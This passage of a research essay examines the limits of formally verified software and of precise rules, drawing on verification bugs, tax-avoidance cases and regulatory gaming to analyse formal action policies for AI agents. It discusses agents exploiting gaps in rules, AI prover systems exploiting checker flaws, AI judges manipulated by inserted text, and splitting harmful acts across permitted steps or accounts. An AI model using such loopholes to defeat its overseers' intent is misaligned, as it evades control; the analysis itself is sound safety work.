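*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) presented the first model detailed enough to show the known attacks. It covered the handshake, the renewal of keys, the power-saving mode and the encryption together. It also dropped the usual assumption of perfect encryption, so an attacker who obtains two different messages encrypted with the same key and number immediately gets the key. The model exhibited the attacks when it included no countermeasures, but Cremers and colleagues proved that the keys stay secret once certain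 countermeasures suggested by Vanhoef and Piessens are added.

Where possible, Cremers and colleagues let the devices in their model do more than real ones. For example, a modeled device may send unencrypted messages even after it has installed a key. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of caution for AI. But the new model still has omissions. It assumes that a device keeps track of only the latest group key (the key that protects broadcast messages), and the analysis does not consider reinstallation of group keys on the receiving side.

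### Sixteen bugs around three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for failures outside the proofs of three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of the same data on several servers. The developers had proved that the servers stay consistent in a defined sense. In Chapar, for example, anyone who can see a reply should also be able to see the message it answers.

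Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the "shim layer", the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. They found none in the protocols themselves, although they spent more than eight months looking. Four of the shim-layer bugs illustrate the assumptions that failed:

| What the verified part relied on | What could really happen | Repair |
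|---|---|---|
| One read from a connection returns a whole request | The read returns part of a request, and the server crashes | Collect the data until the request is complete |
| The network delivers every message | A message goes missing, and some users never see the update | Acknowledge messages and resend lost ones |
| The server always has a saved copy of its data to recover from | The server crashes after deleting the old copy but before saving the new one | Delete the old copy only once the new one is safe |
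| The program has enough working memory | The program runs out of memory and crashes | Include memory use in the proof, which is hard |

The last bug is unusual because the crash occurred in code that a tool had generated directly from verified code. The proof covered what the code computed but not how much memory it would need. Consistency proofs also tend to rule out wrong answers without guaranteeing that servers keep running. Nine of the eleven shim-layer bugs caused servers to crash or hang.

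One specification bug is closer to the problem of action policies. Users of such systems generally expect a request that arrives twice to take effect only once, because otherwise one withdrawal request could debit an account twice. IronFleet's program prevented such repeats, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues switched the protection off by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known of the omission and did not regard the protection as part of the property they were proving. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

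Fonseca and colleagues turned this experiment into a general technique. Their tool disables pieces of a program one at a time and checks whether the program still passes verification. If it does, the specification may be incomplete. Someone writing an action policy could do something similar by listing traces that should be unacceptable and checking whether the proved properties exclude them.

Fonseca and colleagues studied three prototypes and excluded bugs in the operating system, the core verifier and the hardware, so their study doesn't show how often those parts fail. But it is good evidence that the protocols were sound, because the team searched them hard for bugs and had found many protocol bugs in the records of mature, unverified systems.

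### Timing and the processor

A proof about a program's results normally doesn't cover how long the program takes to produce them. If that time depends on a secret key, someone who can measure it may learn something about the key.

Bhargavan's *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* describes a partial defence used at Cryspen, a company that makes verified cryptographic software. The programmer marks certain values as secret, and an automatic check rejects the program if it branches on those values, compares them, uses them to choose a location in memory, or does arithmetic on them that takes longer for some numbers than for others. While verifying their own code, the team found KyberSlash, a timing flaw in several other implementations of Kyber, an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Those implementations divided secret numbers, and the time a division takes can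 depend on the numbers.

The check establishes a property of the source code. This protects the secret only if the compiler does not reintroduce the problem when it translates the source into machine instructions, and the processor does not leak the secret in some other way. Both conditions can fail. Bhargavan (2026) acknowledges in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that compilers sometimes turn carefully written code into code that branches on secrets. Cryspen relies on cautious programming to limit this and does not prove that the compiled program is free of such leaks. It plans to work with researchers who analyse compiled programs directly.

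The proofs for the operating-system kernel seL4, among the best known in the field, have a similar limit. They establish that the kernel's code does what its specification requires, provided the hardware behaves as its formal model describes. Another proof shows that the kernel can keep one program's data from reaching another, but it does not cover leaks through timing, because the model does not represent how long operations take. A kernel can reduce such leaks by clearing or dividing up the processor's caches, the small fast memories that programs share, but only if the processor has a mechanism for doing so.

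### A compression library and its surroundings

In 2026 ten AI agents wrote a compression library called lean-zip, together with proofs about it in Lean, the same language that the Tether researchers used for their invariants. One of the main theorems says that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original:

> decompress(compress(x)) = x, for every x smaller than 2³⁰ bytes (one gigabyte).

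kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library that April. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that the AI agent doing the testing would not know that the code was verified and give up early. Over a night, the agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for failures. In 105,823,818 runs, they found no memory error in the verified code.

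They found two problems elsewhere. One was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. It affected every version of Lean up to then, and the proofs assumed that the runtime was correct. A fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared. The other was a crash in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files. Nobody had proved anything about that part, and it used a size stated in the file without checking it against the file itself. Adding that check, which the standard unzip program already does, would fix the problem.

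The 105 million fuzzing runs are strong evidence that the library is robust, but they cannot show how much of that robustness came from the proofs. Lean's design rules out many memory errors whether or not anyone proves a theorem about the program, and even the unverified archive reader had no memory error of its own. The runs also tested for crashes and memory errors, while the theorem is about whether data come back unchanged after compression and decompression. The theorem alone doesn't guarantee that the library compresses anything, since it would also hold for a pair of functions that left the data as they were.

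### The dispute over Cryspen's libraries

Unlike lean-zip's maker and tester, the two sides in another 2026 case disagreed about which parts had proofs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two of Cryspen's cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Four were in specifications and proofs, and nine were in unverified code. One of the nine had caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal because two versions of the code handled byte order differently.

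Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, had published the first five vulnerabilities on 5 February. Bhargavan replied for Cryspen a week later. He acknowledged two recent bugs, one in fallback code that the tests had not covered and one in an unverified wrapper, and said that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". He added that libcrux was a young library, that parts of it were still unverified, and that its documentation identified the parts that had proofs.

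The same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) identified three faults in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, the standardised form of Kyber. The simplest concerns a formula for expanding a compressed number y of d bits. With q = 3329, the standard requires

> Decompress(y) = ⌊(q·y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Adding half the divisor first makes the result round to the nearest whole number. Cryspen's specification added 1664 instead, which is half of 3329 and belongs in the neighbouring formula for compression. For d = 4 and y = 0, the specification therefore gives 104, when the answer should be 0. Symbolic Software overstates the error slightly in saying that the two formulas disagree on every input, since for d = 11 both turn zero into zero. But the specification was certainly wrong.

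The program that users ran had the correct formula, so it did not match its specification. A completed proof would have exposed the mismatch, but by default the build system accepted that module's proofs without checking them. The second fault was a missing step in the specification of encryption, and again the program was correct and the proof unchecked. The third was a false statement within a proof, that certain 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit. The default settings skipped this proof too, although Cryspen's documentation listed the module as fully verified. Symbolic Software proposed a one-line correction for each fault.

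If "bugs in verified code" means bugs in the running program, Bhargavan's statement is compatible with all three of these problems, since Symbolic Software did not show that any of them made the program misbehave. But code is verified only if someone has checked the proof, and nobody had done so here, so the documentation would have misled anyone who relied on it. Bhargavan wrote that Cryspen reruns its proofs automatically and that every change must pass them, but Symbolic Software searched the repository and found that no automated test ever switched on the full check.

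The argument grew bitter, and both firms have a commercial interest in it. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes for the earlier vulnerabilities, then adopted those fixes. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post critical of Cryspen, quotes Bhargavan telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". By the time of *The Verification Facade* (2026), Symbolic Software had counted sixteen vulnerabilities across six projects and turned to the tools that Cryspen uses for verification.

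Kobeissi also compared Cryspen's work with verified code from Amazon and found the same kinds of failure in both. The two differed in how they managed those failures, including whether they ran the proofs automatically and documented clearly what the proofs covered. These practices matter for action policies too, because an organisation that edits its agent's rules every month needs to rerun the proofs each time and know if any have been switched off to save time.

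### Flaws in proof checkers

All of this assumes that a proof checker accepts only valid proofs. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025), by the software writer Hillel Wayne, mentions checker errors only for completeness, calling them "so much rarer than every other way verified code goes wrong". In March 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reported on his blog that people had used AI to find seven such errors in Rocq, a rival proof assistant formerly called Coq.

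In July, someone published an apparent formal disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Three days later another programmer traced the result to a flaw in Lean's kernel, the small core that checks every proof. In an advisory of 2 August, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) showed that the flaw also allowed a proof that 0 = 1. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so someone exploiting the flaw could have "proved" any safety property.

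De Moura submitted a fix the day the flaw was reported. The next day's test version of Lean included it, but no stable release did when Brossard wrote. Brossard advised anyone relying on Lean for security to recheck their proofs with the repaired kernel. The false Collatz proof had also passed Nanoda, an independently written checker for Lean. Such second checkers are the usual safeguard, and de Moura had argued in March that an exploit against one kernel would fail on another. He commented that "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are so good at exploiting flaws of this kind.

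The flaw took deliberate effort to exploit, so someone writing an honest proof was unlikely to trigger it, and Wayne may still be right about accidents. The risk is greater when whoever writes the proof gains from having it accepted, even if it is invalid. An AI system rewarded for every proof that passes the checker would be in that position. If such a system wrote the proofs about an action policy, a flaw in the checker would matter much more than it does when careful people write them.

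### From machines to people and institutions

Completed proofs have generally held up well within the limits of what they stated. HACL*, an older cryptographic library that Bhargavan helped to develop, has 245,000 lines of verified source code and has been in use for nine years, including in Firefox and Linux. Bhargavan reports that in that time the developers had to correct its specifications twice, and users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified code that connect it to particular machines. According to the kirancodes.me post, researchers testing a verified compiler called CompCert in 2011 similarly found no bugs in its verified optimisations but found some in its unverified front end.

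The failures clustered at the boundary between verified code and the things its developers assumed would work. This is partly because people looked there, but the pattern is still useful because the boundary is often small. In the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, the faulty parts typically came to a few hundred lines, so testers could concentrate on those. The team's toolkit could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

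Some action policies have a similar boundary. Tether's invariants concern files, labels and network addresses, and its trusted base consists of software that people can test. For such policies, the record of verified software is a fairly good guide to what to expect. It is less reliable when a policy is meant to prevent harm to people, because the world model then has to include those people and the institutions they deal with.

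Suppose a clinic lets an agent move appointments as long as each patient still has one within fourteen days of the original date. The world model contains patients, dates and doctors, and the clinic proves that no permitted sequence of actions makes anyone wait longer than that. The agent moves a procedure from Thursday to the Saturday of the following week. The patient stopped taking a blood thinner to prepare for Thursday and now goes nine more days without it. The proof is correct and the booking system worked without error, but the model did not include what patients do before they arrive.

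The clinic can add medication to its model, much as Cremers and colleagues added the power-saving mode to theirs. But the researchers were working from a written standard of more than three thousand pages, which sets out what the devices are supposed to do. No comparable document lists everything a patient might do because of an appointment, so the clinic would have trouble knowing when its model was complete.

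The clinic also cannot easily err on the side of caution by assuming the worst about the people it emails. Cremers and colleagues gave their attacker control of the entire network and could still complete the proof, because encryption protects a message no matter who intercepts it. But if a model allows the recipient of an email to do anything with its contents, the only policy that passes is one that forbids emailing sensitive information. To prove anything useful, the model has to assume something about how people behave, for example that colleagues do not forward confidential files, even though some of them will.

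Assumptions about people and institutions also go out of date. Wayne points out that the environment verified software runs in can change after release, so verifying it once is not enough. A bank can change its refund terms in an afternoon, and staff who leave a company may stay on its list of approved recipients. People also adapt to the agent. Patients who learn that it will move any appointment immediately may start booking slots they are not sure they need, and the clinic's fourteen-day rule would then be based on inaccurate waiting times.

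Even with a complete model, it would still be hard to state which outcomes to forbid, a problem that Wayne says "comes up a lot when dealing with human/business concepts". The clinic can state precisely that no appointment may move by more than fourteen days, but it is harder to state precisely that the move must leave no patient worse off.

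## Keeping to the words of a rule while defeating its purpose

Legislatures have struggled with the clinic's problem for at least a century. They can state precisely which payments to tax and at what rate, but they can't write an equally precise rule against avoiding the tax through arrangements they failed to foresee. Taxpayers have good reason to look for such arrangements, and the larger ones pay specialists to do it. Courts have therefore often had to decide whether someone who met every written condition for a tax benefit should receive it.

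### Evasion, avoidance and planning

Tax evasion means breaking the rules, for example by leaving income off a return. Tax avoidance means keeping to the words of the rules to get a result the legislature did not intend. Tax planning means using the rules as the legislature intended, such as by saving into a pension to reduce a tax bill. Many American lawyers call any lawful way of paying less tax "avoidance", but the distinction is still useful.

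Under an action policy, evasion is any trace outside Permit(P), the set of traces that the rules permit. Avoidance is any permitted trace in the gap, and planning is any other permitted trace. A perfect checker would therefore prevent all evasion but no avoidance. The airline agent's cabin upgrade was avoidance if the airline would have objected to it, and planning if the airline would have welcomed the extra fare.

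Whether an arrangement is tax avoidance or tax planning depends on what the legislature intended. The wish to pay less tax does not distinguish the two, because someone saving into a pension wants that too. The central question in the best-known American case on the subject was how to determine the legislature's intent.

### *Gregory v. Helvering*

In the U.S. Supreme Court tax case *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Evelyn Gregory owned all the stock of the United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United had simply transferred them to her, she would have owed income tax on a dividend.

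The Revenue Act of 1928 offered another route. A shareholder who received stock under a plan of corporate "reorganization" owed no tax on receiving it. The Act's definition of a reorganization included any transfer by one company of all or part of its assets to another, if the first company or its stockholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. Gregory took these steps:

| Date in 1928 | What happened | Result under the Act's wording |
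|---|---|---|
| 18 September | Gregory had a new company, Averill, set up in Delaware | None yet |
| 21 September | United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all its own shares to Gregory | United's stockholder controlled Averill, so this was a reorganization and Gregory owed no tax on the Averill shares |
| 24 September | Averill dissolved and distributed the Monitor shares to Gregory | Gregory held the Monitor shares without having received a dividend |
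| Immediately afterwards | Gregory sold the Monitor shares for $133,333.33 | Gregory reported a capital gain |

Gregory subtracted a cost of $57,325.45 from the sale proceeds and reported a gain of $76,007.88, which qualified for a lower tax rate than ordinary income. The Commissioner of Internal Revenue ignored the reorganization and treated the full $133,333.33 as a dividend.

A checker could apply the Act's definition quite easily. It would need to know which company had transferred assets to which, and who controlled the recipient immediately afterwards. On 21 September both facts favoured Gregory.

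The Board of Tax Appeals also found in Gregory's favour, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision. The court did not object to Gregory's trying to save tax. *Tax Planning in the Economic Substance Era* (2023) quotes its statement that if the statute had been meant to allow what was done, it would be "of no consequence that it was all an elaborate scheme" to escape income tax.

The Supreme Court agreed in January 1935. It accepted that people may use legal means to reduce their taxes or avoid them altogether. But it held that a "transfer" in this part of the Act meant one made as part of a plan to reorganise a business. Averill was a validly formed company, but it had never done any business and nobody had intended it to. Its only function was to pass shares from United to Gregory.

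It is unclear whether the Court thought that Gregory had failed to comply with the Act or had complied and should lose anyway. The Court wrote that the undertaking was "conducted according to the terms" of the definition, but also that it lay outside the statute's plain intent. The difference matters for formal policies. If the Court was interpreting the word "reorganization", it was working out what P already meant, and a programmer could try to add the missing condition to the formal rules. If it was overriding the words, it was applying a second test that P did not contain. Ninety years later, American judges still disagreed about which of these approaches courts may take.

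### The economic substance doctrine

Later courts developed *Gregory* into the economic substance doctrine, under which they disregard a transaction that meets the literal terms of the tax code but achieves nothing except a tax saving. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* explains that detailed rules let taxpayers and the government calculate taxable income fairly accurately and predictably, and that taxpayers generally may rely on them when planning. The doctrine is in tension with this predictability, because a court can deny the benefit of a transaction that satisfies the rules.

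In 2010 Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into section 7701(o) of the tax code. *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* (Preng, Webber and Vasquez, 2026) describes its two-part test. A transaction to which the doctrine is "relevant" has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, in both cases apart from federal income tax. Gregory's use of Averill would fail both parts, because it left her with the same shares that a dividend would have delivered and its only purpose was to change the tax on them.

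The U.S. *Internal Revenue Code* adds a penalty of 20 per cent of the unpaid tax when a transaction fails this test, or 40 per cent if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the relevant facts. An amended return does not count as disclosure if the taxpayer files it after the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has contacted them about an examination. Preng and colleagues note that taxpayers generally cannot escape the penalty by showing that they acted reasonably and in good faith.

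Even so, the penalty may deter less than it seems to. Suppose a scheme saves tax T, and there is a probability p that the IRS challenges it and wins, in which case the firm must pay T and a penalty at rate f. The expected gain from the scheme is

> (1 − p)T − pfT,

which is positive whenever p < 1/(1 + f). At a 20 per cent penalty, a firm that cares only about the expected money gains from the scheme unless its chance of losing exceeds 83 per cent. At 40 per cent the figure is 71 per cent. Legal fees, interest and damage to the firm's reputation would lower both thresholds. But for years after 2010 the IRS used the doctrine sparingly, and it began to raise it aggressively only in 2022, according to Preng and colleagues.

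One recent tax penalty case shows that avoidance and evasion of a rule's terms can be hard to tell apart. A Texas eye surgeon set up two small insurance companies, and his businesses paid them just over $4.5 million in premiums. Over the same years, commercial insurance for those businesses cost between about $68,000 and $106,000 a year. In *Patel v. Commissioner*, the US Tax Court upheld penalties for lack of economic substance (Jones, 2025). But the court had already ruled that the payments were not insurance premiums for tax purposes, so the arrangement failed under the ordinary rules, and the economic substance doctrine mainly affected the penalty.

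### A disputed override

The doctrine mattered much more in the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026). Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, had found a mismatch between provisions of a 2017 tax law. It worked with its advisers to design transactions that would exploit the mismatch, went through sixteen versions of the plan, and carried it out over four days in December 2018. The company then claimed a $2.4 billion deduction and sued for a refund of nearly $110 million.

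For the appeal, the government did not dispute that Liberty Global had complied mechanically with the tax code. Liberty Global had admitted that the first three of its four steps did not meaningfully change its economic position and served no substantial purpose apart from tax. The court therefore had to decide whether the economic substance doctrine could override literal compliance, and it held by two votes to one that it could. The majority quoted a 2010 House report, which acknowledges that rules alone cannot efficiently settle in advance how to tax "every conceivable transaction".

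The Treasury had also tried to fix the rules directly by issuing a retroactive regulation aimed at the mismatch. The trial court held the regulation invalid because the Treasury had not first invited public comment, so it was the general doctrine that stopped the scheme.

Liberty Global also argued that the doctrine did not apply to ordinary business choices, such as forming a company, and that its steps were all such choices. The majority judged the steps as a whole and rejected the argument. It warned that if including a basic transaction were enough to exempt a scheme, tax advisers would quickly learn to include one. Any fixed exemption from an anti-avoidance standard would itself be a precise rule, which people could exploit in the same way as the rules the standard protects.

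The majority accepted that Congress can reward a transaction that has no economic substance. It discussed the DISC, a type of company Congress created to give exporters a tax benefit through such transactions. A court cannot strike down these transactions merely for being artificial, because Congress authorised them. To apply the doctrine, a court therefore needs some account of what Congress wanted, as well as the facts of the transaction.

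Judge Eid, dissenting, thought this gave the courts too much freedom. The statute applies only where the doctrine is "relevant", and Eid argued that judges must establish relevance separately, from earlier cases, before asking whether a transaction has substance. Otherwise, Eid wrote, the government has "a blank check" to attack transactions it dislikes. The Tax Court had taken a similar view of relevance in the eye surgeon's case, although it found the doctrine relevant there. In August, the full Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case, although three judges favoured doing so (*Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States*, 2026). The National Taxpayers Union had urged the court to step in, calling the IRS's approach "I know it when I see it" in *Liberty Global Decision Needs Full Attention of Tenth Circuit*.

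### The British rule

Other countries have written general anti-avoidance rules into statute. The UK did so in the *Finance Act 2013*. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *The UK's General Anti-Abuse Rule*, says the rule targets arrangements that are within the letter of the law but are not what Parliament intended.

The Act sets a two-stage test. The first stage is met if it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of an arrangement. Under the second stage, such an arrangement is abusive if entering into it or carrying it out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the relevant tax provisions. Anyone applying the second stage must consider all the circumstances, including whether the results fit the policy behind the provisions, whether the steps are contrived or abnormal, and whether the arrangement is meant to exploit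 a shortcoming in the law. If the arrangement followed an established practice that the tax authority had accepted at the time, that is evidence against abuse.

The repetition in "reasonably" and "reasonable" is deliberate. *Draft GAAR double reasonableness test* (Hatjantonas, 2012) explains that the test became known as the double reasonableness test after the lawyer Graham Aaronson proposed an earlier form of it. A judge who thinks an arrangement unreasonable must also ask whether a reasonable person could think otherwise. If one could, the arrangement stands. The rule therefore allows some avoidance to protect people whose planning is merely aggressive.

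If an arrangement is abusive, the tax authority adjusts the tax by a "just and reasonable" amount. An independent panel gives its opinion before the authority can issue a final notice. Macfarlanes' *The GAAR* (2012), an article from another law firm, objected that the proposed rule used reasonableness rather than artificiality as its main filter, and argued that this would make normal tax planning uncertain.

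### Rules and standards

Legal theorists call a law a rule if it settles in advance what people may do, and a standard if it leaves part of that decision until after they have acted. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving dangerously is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the leading work on the choice between them, separates this choice from the question of how detailed a law should be. A rule can be simple or extremely complex, as long as its author decides what it requires before anyone acts.

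Rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. If writing costs R for a rule and S for a standard, and each application costs r and s respectively, then over n applications the rule is cheaper when

> R + nr < S + ns, or n > (R − S)/(s − r).

For example, if a precise rule costs £50,000 more to write than a vague standard and saves £5 each time someone applies it, it recovers the extra cost after 10,000 uses. Rules therefore tend to suit conduct that happens often. Kaplow argues that rules also guide behaviour better, because people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires.

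An AI agent that makes two thousand tool calls a day would reach 10,000 in five days, so the calculation seems to favour formal rules for agents. But it leaves out the loss when a rule gives the wrong answer, and it assumes that conduct doesn't change in response to the rule. David Weisbach's *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) explains why neither simplification works for tax. A rule that mistreats a rare transaction does little damage while the transaction remains rare. But once taxpayers notice that the transaction saves them money, they carry it out on purpose and it becomes common. The drafters must then write further rules for transactions that nobody would undertake except to save tax, which makes the law more complicated. If they can also rely on a standard, they can write simpler rules for ordinary business and leave unusual cases to the courts.

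Weisbach's argument is strong, but standards are harder to apply consistently than it might suggest. Choi observes in *The Substantive Canons of Tax Law* that anti-abuse doctrines have traditionally weighed many facts about a taxpayer's case without reference to the particular statute. Some judges consider the statute anyway, which has produced inconsistency and confusion. The disagreement over *Liberty Global* is partly of this kind, since the judges could not agree on what they had to establish before applying the test.

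### How firms respond to precise tests

Court cases show that avoidance happens, but not how common it is. To find out, economists have studied regulations in which a firm's costs depend on a measured number, and compared that number with what it was supposed to measure.

One such number is the official fuel consumption of European cars. The European Union limited the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars each manufacturer sold, and it took the figures from a laboratory test. Burning a litre of a given fuel always releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide, so a car that uses more fuel on the road than in the laboratory also emits more. Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee, in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2021), used fuel-card records from the Netherlands to calculate how much fuel cars really used, and compared this with the official ratings:

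> excess = (consumption on the road ÷ consumption in the laboratory) − 1.

Some excess is normal, because real driving is harder on a car than the test was. But the excess rose from below 20 per cent in the years before the limits to more than 40 per cent for models from the mid-2010s. A car rated at 5 litres per 100 kilometres would once have used less than 6 litres on the road, and later used more than 7. If manufacturers had met the limits only by building more efficient cars, the excess should have stayed fairly steady. Drivers' habits are unlikely to have changed enough to explain the rise.

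Much of the increase probably came from avoidance, since the test procedure gave manufacturers a lot of freedom in how they prepared a car. Volkswagen's diesel scandal was evasion, because its software detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran, which American law specifically prohibited. The EU began replacing the old laboratory test in 2017.

In most of Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, car buyers benefited from the gaming, even when the ratings misled them, because gaming the test was cheaper than improving the car and manufacturers passed on some of the savings. The gaming harmed the people the limits were supposed to protect from climate change, who were not party to the sale.

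Bank regulation provides a cleaner comparison. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, which absorbs losses if borrowers default. From 2007, German banks could use their own statistical models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and a lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement. Banks introduced the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under the new system and others under the old one, where the requirement did not depend on the bank's estimate.

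Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig used this overlap in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). For loans under the new system, the banks' estimates were about 0.5 to 1 percentage point below actual default rates. These loans had lower capital requirements than loans under the old system, yet they defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests their loan officers knew about the risk the models understated. Banks with more to gain from low estimates understated the risk more.

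Here the formula for capital may have been sound, but banks supplied one of its inputs and benefited from getting it wrong. Palumbo and colleagues' condition of faithful observation addresses the same danger for a checker, which cannot enforce a rule properly if the agent can influence the facts the checker receives.

Before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, banks also exploited the wording of a capital rule more directly. They set up separate vehicles, called conduits, that borrowed from investors for short periods to buy long-term assets. The banks guaranteed that the investors would get their money back. A guarantee against credit losses required as much capital as holding the assets directly, but a "liquidity" guarantee, which nominally covered only assets that had not defaulted, required a tenth of that or less. On $1 billion of assets with an 8 per cent requirement, a bank giving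 a liquidity guarantee needed at most $8 million of capital instead of $80 million. The loans came due so quickly that investors could usually use this guarantee before the assets counted as being in default, so it protected them almost as well as a guarantee against credit losses.

Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez examined these conduits in *Securitization without Risk Transfer* (2013). By the time of the crisis, banks were using them to hold $1.3 trillion in assets. Banks with less capital made more use of the guarantees that reduced their capital requirements, as one would expect if avoiding the requirements was an important motive. When the market collapsed, the banks bore most of the losses, rather than the outside investors. Regulators have since changed the rules that made the arrangement attractive.

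These studies show that the gap between a measure and its purpose can grow after the measure comes into force, so a test that was accurate when regulators adopted it can be a poor guide a few years later. They do not show that precise tests are useless, since European cars may well have become more efficient under the limits, though by much less than the ratings suggested.

### Deciding before the action

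The courts in *Gregory* had hindsight, which a checker would lack. When the Supreme Court ruled, more than six years after the transaction, the judges knew that Averill had existed for six days and had done nothing except pass on some shares. A checker would have had to decide on 21 September 1928, when Averill was three days old and might have gone on to trade for decades. A policy could require a new company to keep the assets for a year, but a taxpayer could wait out the year, and an honest business that failed after six months would lose the tax relief.

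Tax authorities can also reverse most of the harm they deal with. If they find an abusive scheme four years later, they can assess the missing tax and charge interest. But nobody can undo a competitor's reading of a confidential email, or a patient's nine days without a blood thinner. A standard applied only after such actions can lead to punishment or compensation, but it can't prevent the harm.

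Penalties also influence whoever expects to pay them. A company that is liable for its agent's actions has a reason to choose and supervise the agent carefully. But the agent, not the company, searches for the actions, and it loses no money when the company pays a fine.

Formal rules may make a standard more necessary. *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations* (Lawsky, 2024) suggests that translating existing tax law into a formal language could make abusive tax shelters easier to develop, including for people with little tax expertise, and that the law might then have to change how it deals with shelters. The same concern could apply to an action policy, which is written in a formal language from the start.

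The author of an action policy has an advantage over a court. A company can write down what each rule is for, and a checker can suspend an unusual action while someone asks the person who wrote the rule. Judges have to infer the purpose of a 1928 statute from its text and history, because they cannot ask the legislature that passed it.

### Adding a judge of purpose

This suggests a reply to the argument that a checker can apply only computable tests. The rules could include a clause that forbids defeating their purpose, and a person or a second AI model could apply it before each action takes effect. Anthropic's rewording of the airline policy relied on the agent's own model to apply such a clause, whereas a separate judge would not depend on the agent's cooperation.

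Adding the judge need not weaken the existing proof. Suppose the judge can block actions that the formal rules allow but cannot allow actions that they block. The traces that get past both are then a subset of Permit(P). The original guarantee covers every trace in Permit(P), so it still covers all of these. Anti-avoidance doctrines generally work in one direction too, since the government can set aside the form of a transaction while the taxpayer who chose that form is usually stuck with it. (Information leaks are an exception, because an outsider might learn something from what the judge blocks.)

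The proof doesn't show how many harmful traces the judge will catch. That depends on the judge's error rates, and in Ray's tests most AI judges made far more errors when an adversary could insert text into the material under review. A person is harder to manipulate this way but is slower and more expensive. If each human review took two minutes, an agent that makes two thousand tool calls a day would need almost 67 hours of review a day. In terms of Kaplow's comparison, an AI judge makes a standard much cheaper to apply, so standards become practical where they were once too expensive, but its decisions may still be wrong.

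Adding a judge of purpose also makes it harder to predict what an agent will be allowed to do. Under formal rules alone, the people who rely on the agent can work this out in advance. With a judge of purpose, they may find out only when the judge blocks an action halfway through a task, perhaps after the agent has cancelled one booking and before it has made the next. Tax courts publish their reasons and follow precedent, yet the judges in *Liberty Global* disagreed after years of litigation with expert lawyers on both sides. An AI judge that gave different answers to similar requests would be even harder to plan around.

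An author also has to decide what the judge should do when a rule's purpose is unclear. The British test resolves doubt in the taxpayer's favour, blocking an arrangement only if no reasonable person could defend it. That makes sense when the alternative is letting officials demand money based on a debatable opinion. For an agent about to do something irreversible, an author might reverse the test and allow the action only if no reasonable reviewer would object. The reversed test would catch more avoidance, but it would also block much legitimate work, including some that the formal rules were written to permit. An author could use the British test for actions that are easy to undo and the reversed test for the rest. Someone would then have to define which actions are easy to undo, and an agent could look for harmful actions that met the definition.

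## Harm assembled from individually permitted steps

A judge of purpose who sees only one action at a time can be misled in the same way as a formal rule. Each action may be reasonable by itself, while the whole trace has an effect that the policy's authors would have forbidden. The problem is plainest when the policy has no memory. If A is the set of actions that pass its test, the policy permits every trace built from them, in any order and any number:

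> Permit(P) = {a₁a₂…aₙ : every aᵢ belongs to A}.

A policy that takes earlier actions into account permits fewer traces, but the problem remains if it keeps track of the wrong things.

Splitting means dividing one act into smaller acts of the same kind, such as paying a £9,000 bill in ten parts when payments above £1,000 need approval. Combination means performing different acts, none of which is a smaller version of the forbidden act. The airline agent did this when it upgraded a cabin and then changed the flights. People can spread the steps of either kind across several agents or accounts, so that even a complete record of one account looks harmless.

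These patterns call for different remedies. A running total can expose splitting, because the parts add up to something the policy already measures. A cabin upgrade and a change of flights don't add up to any such total, so someone has to know in advance that the combination is a problem. When the steps are spread over several accounts, neither method works until someone has established that the accounts are linked.

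### The $10,000 cash report

American banking law has dealt with splitting for about forty years. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to report certain transactions to help investigators trace money from crime. These include any cash transaction above $10,000. The Treasury set that threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by GAO, Congress's watchdog.

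Customers could avoid a report by splitting a large transaction into smaller ones, which is called structuring. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, a guide for prosecutors, says that drug traffickers used this method to launder money and that several appeals courts did not consider it a crime. In October 1986, Congress made structuring a crime when done "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirement.

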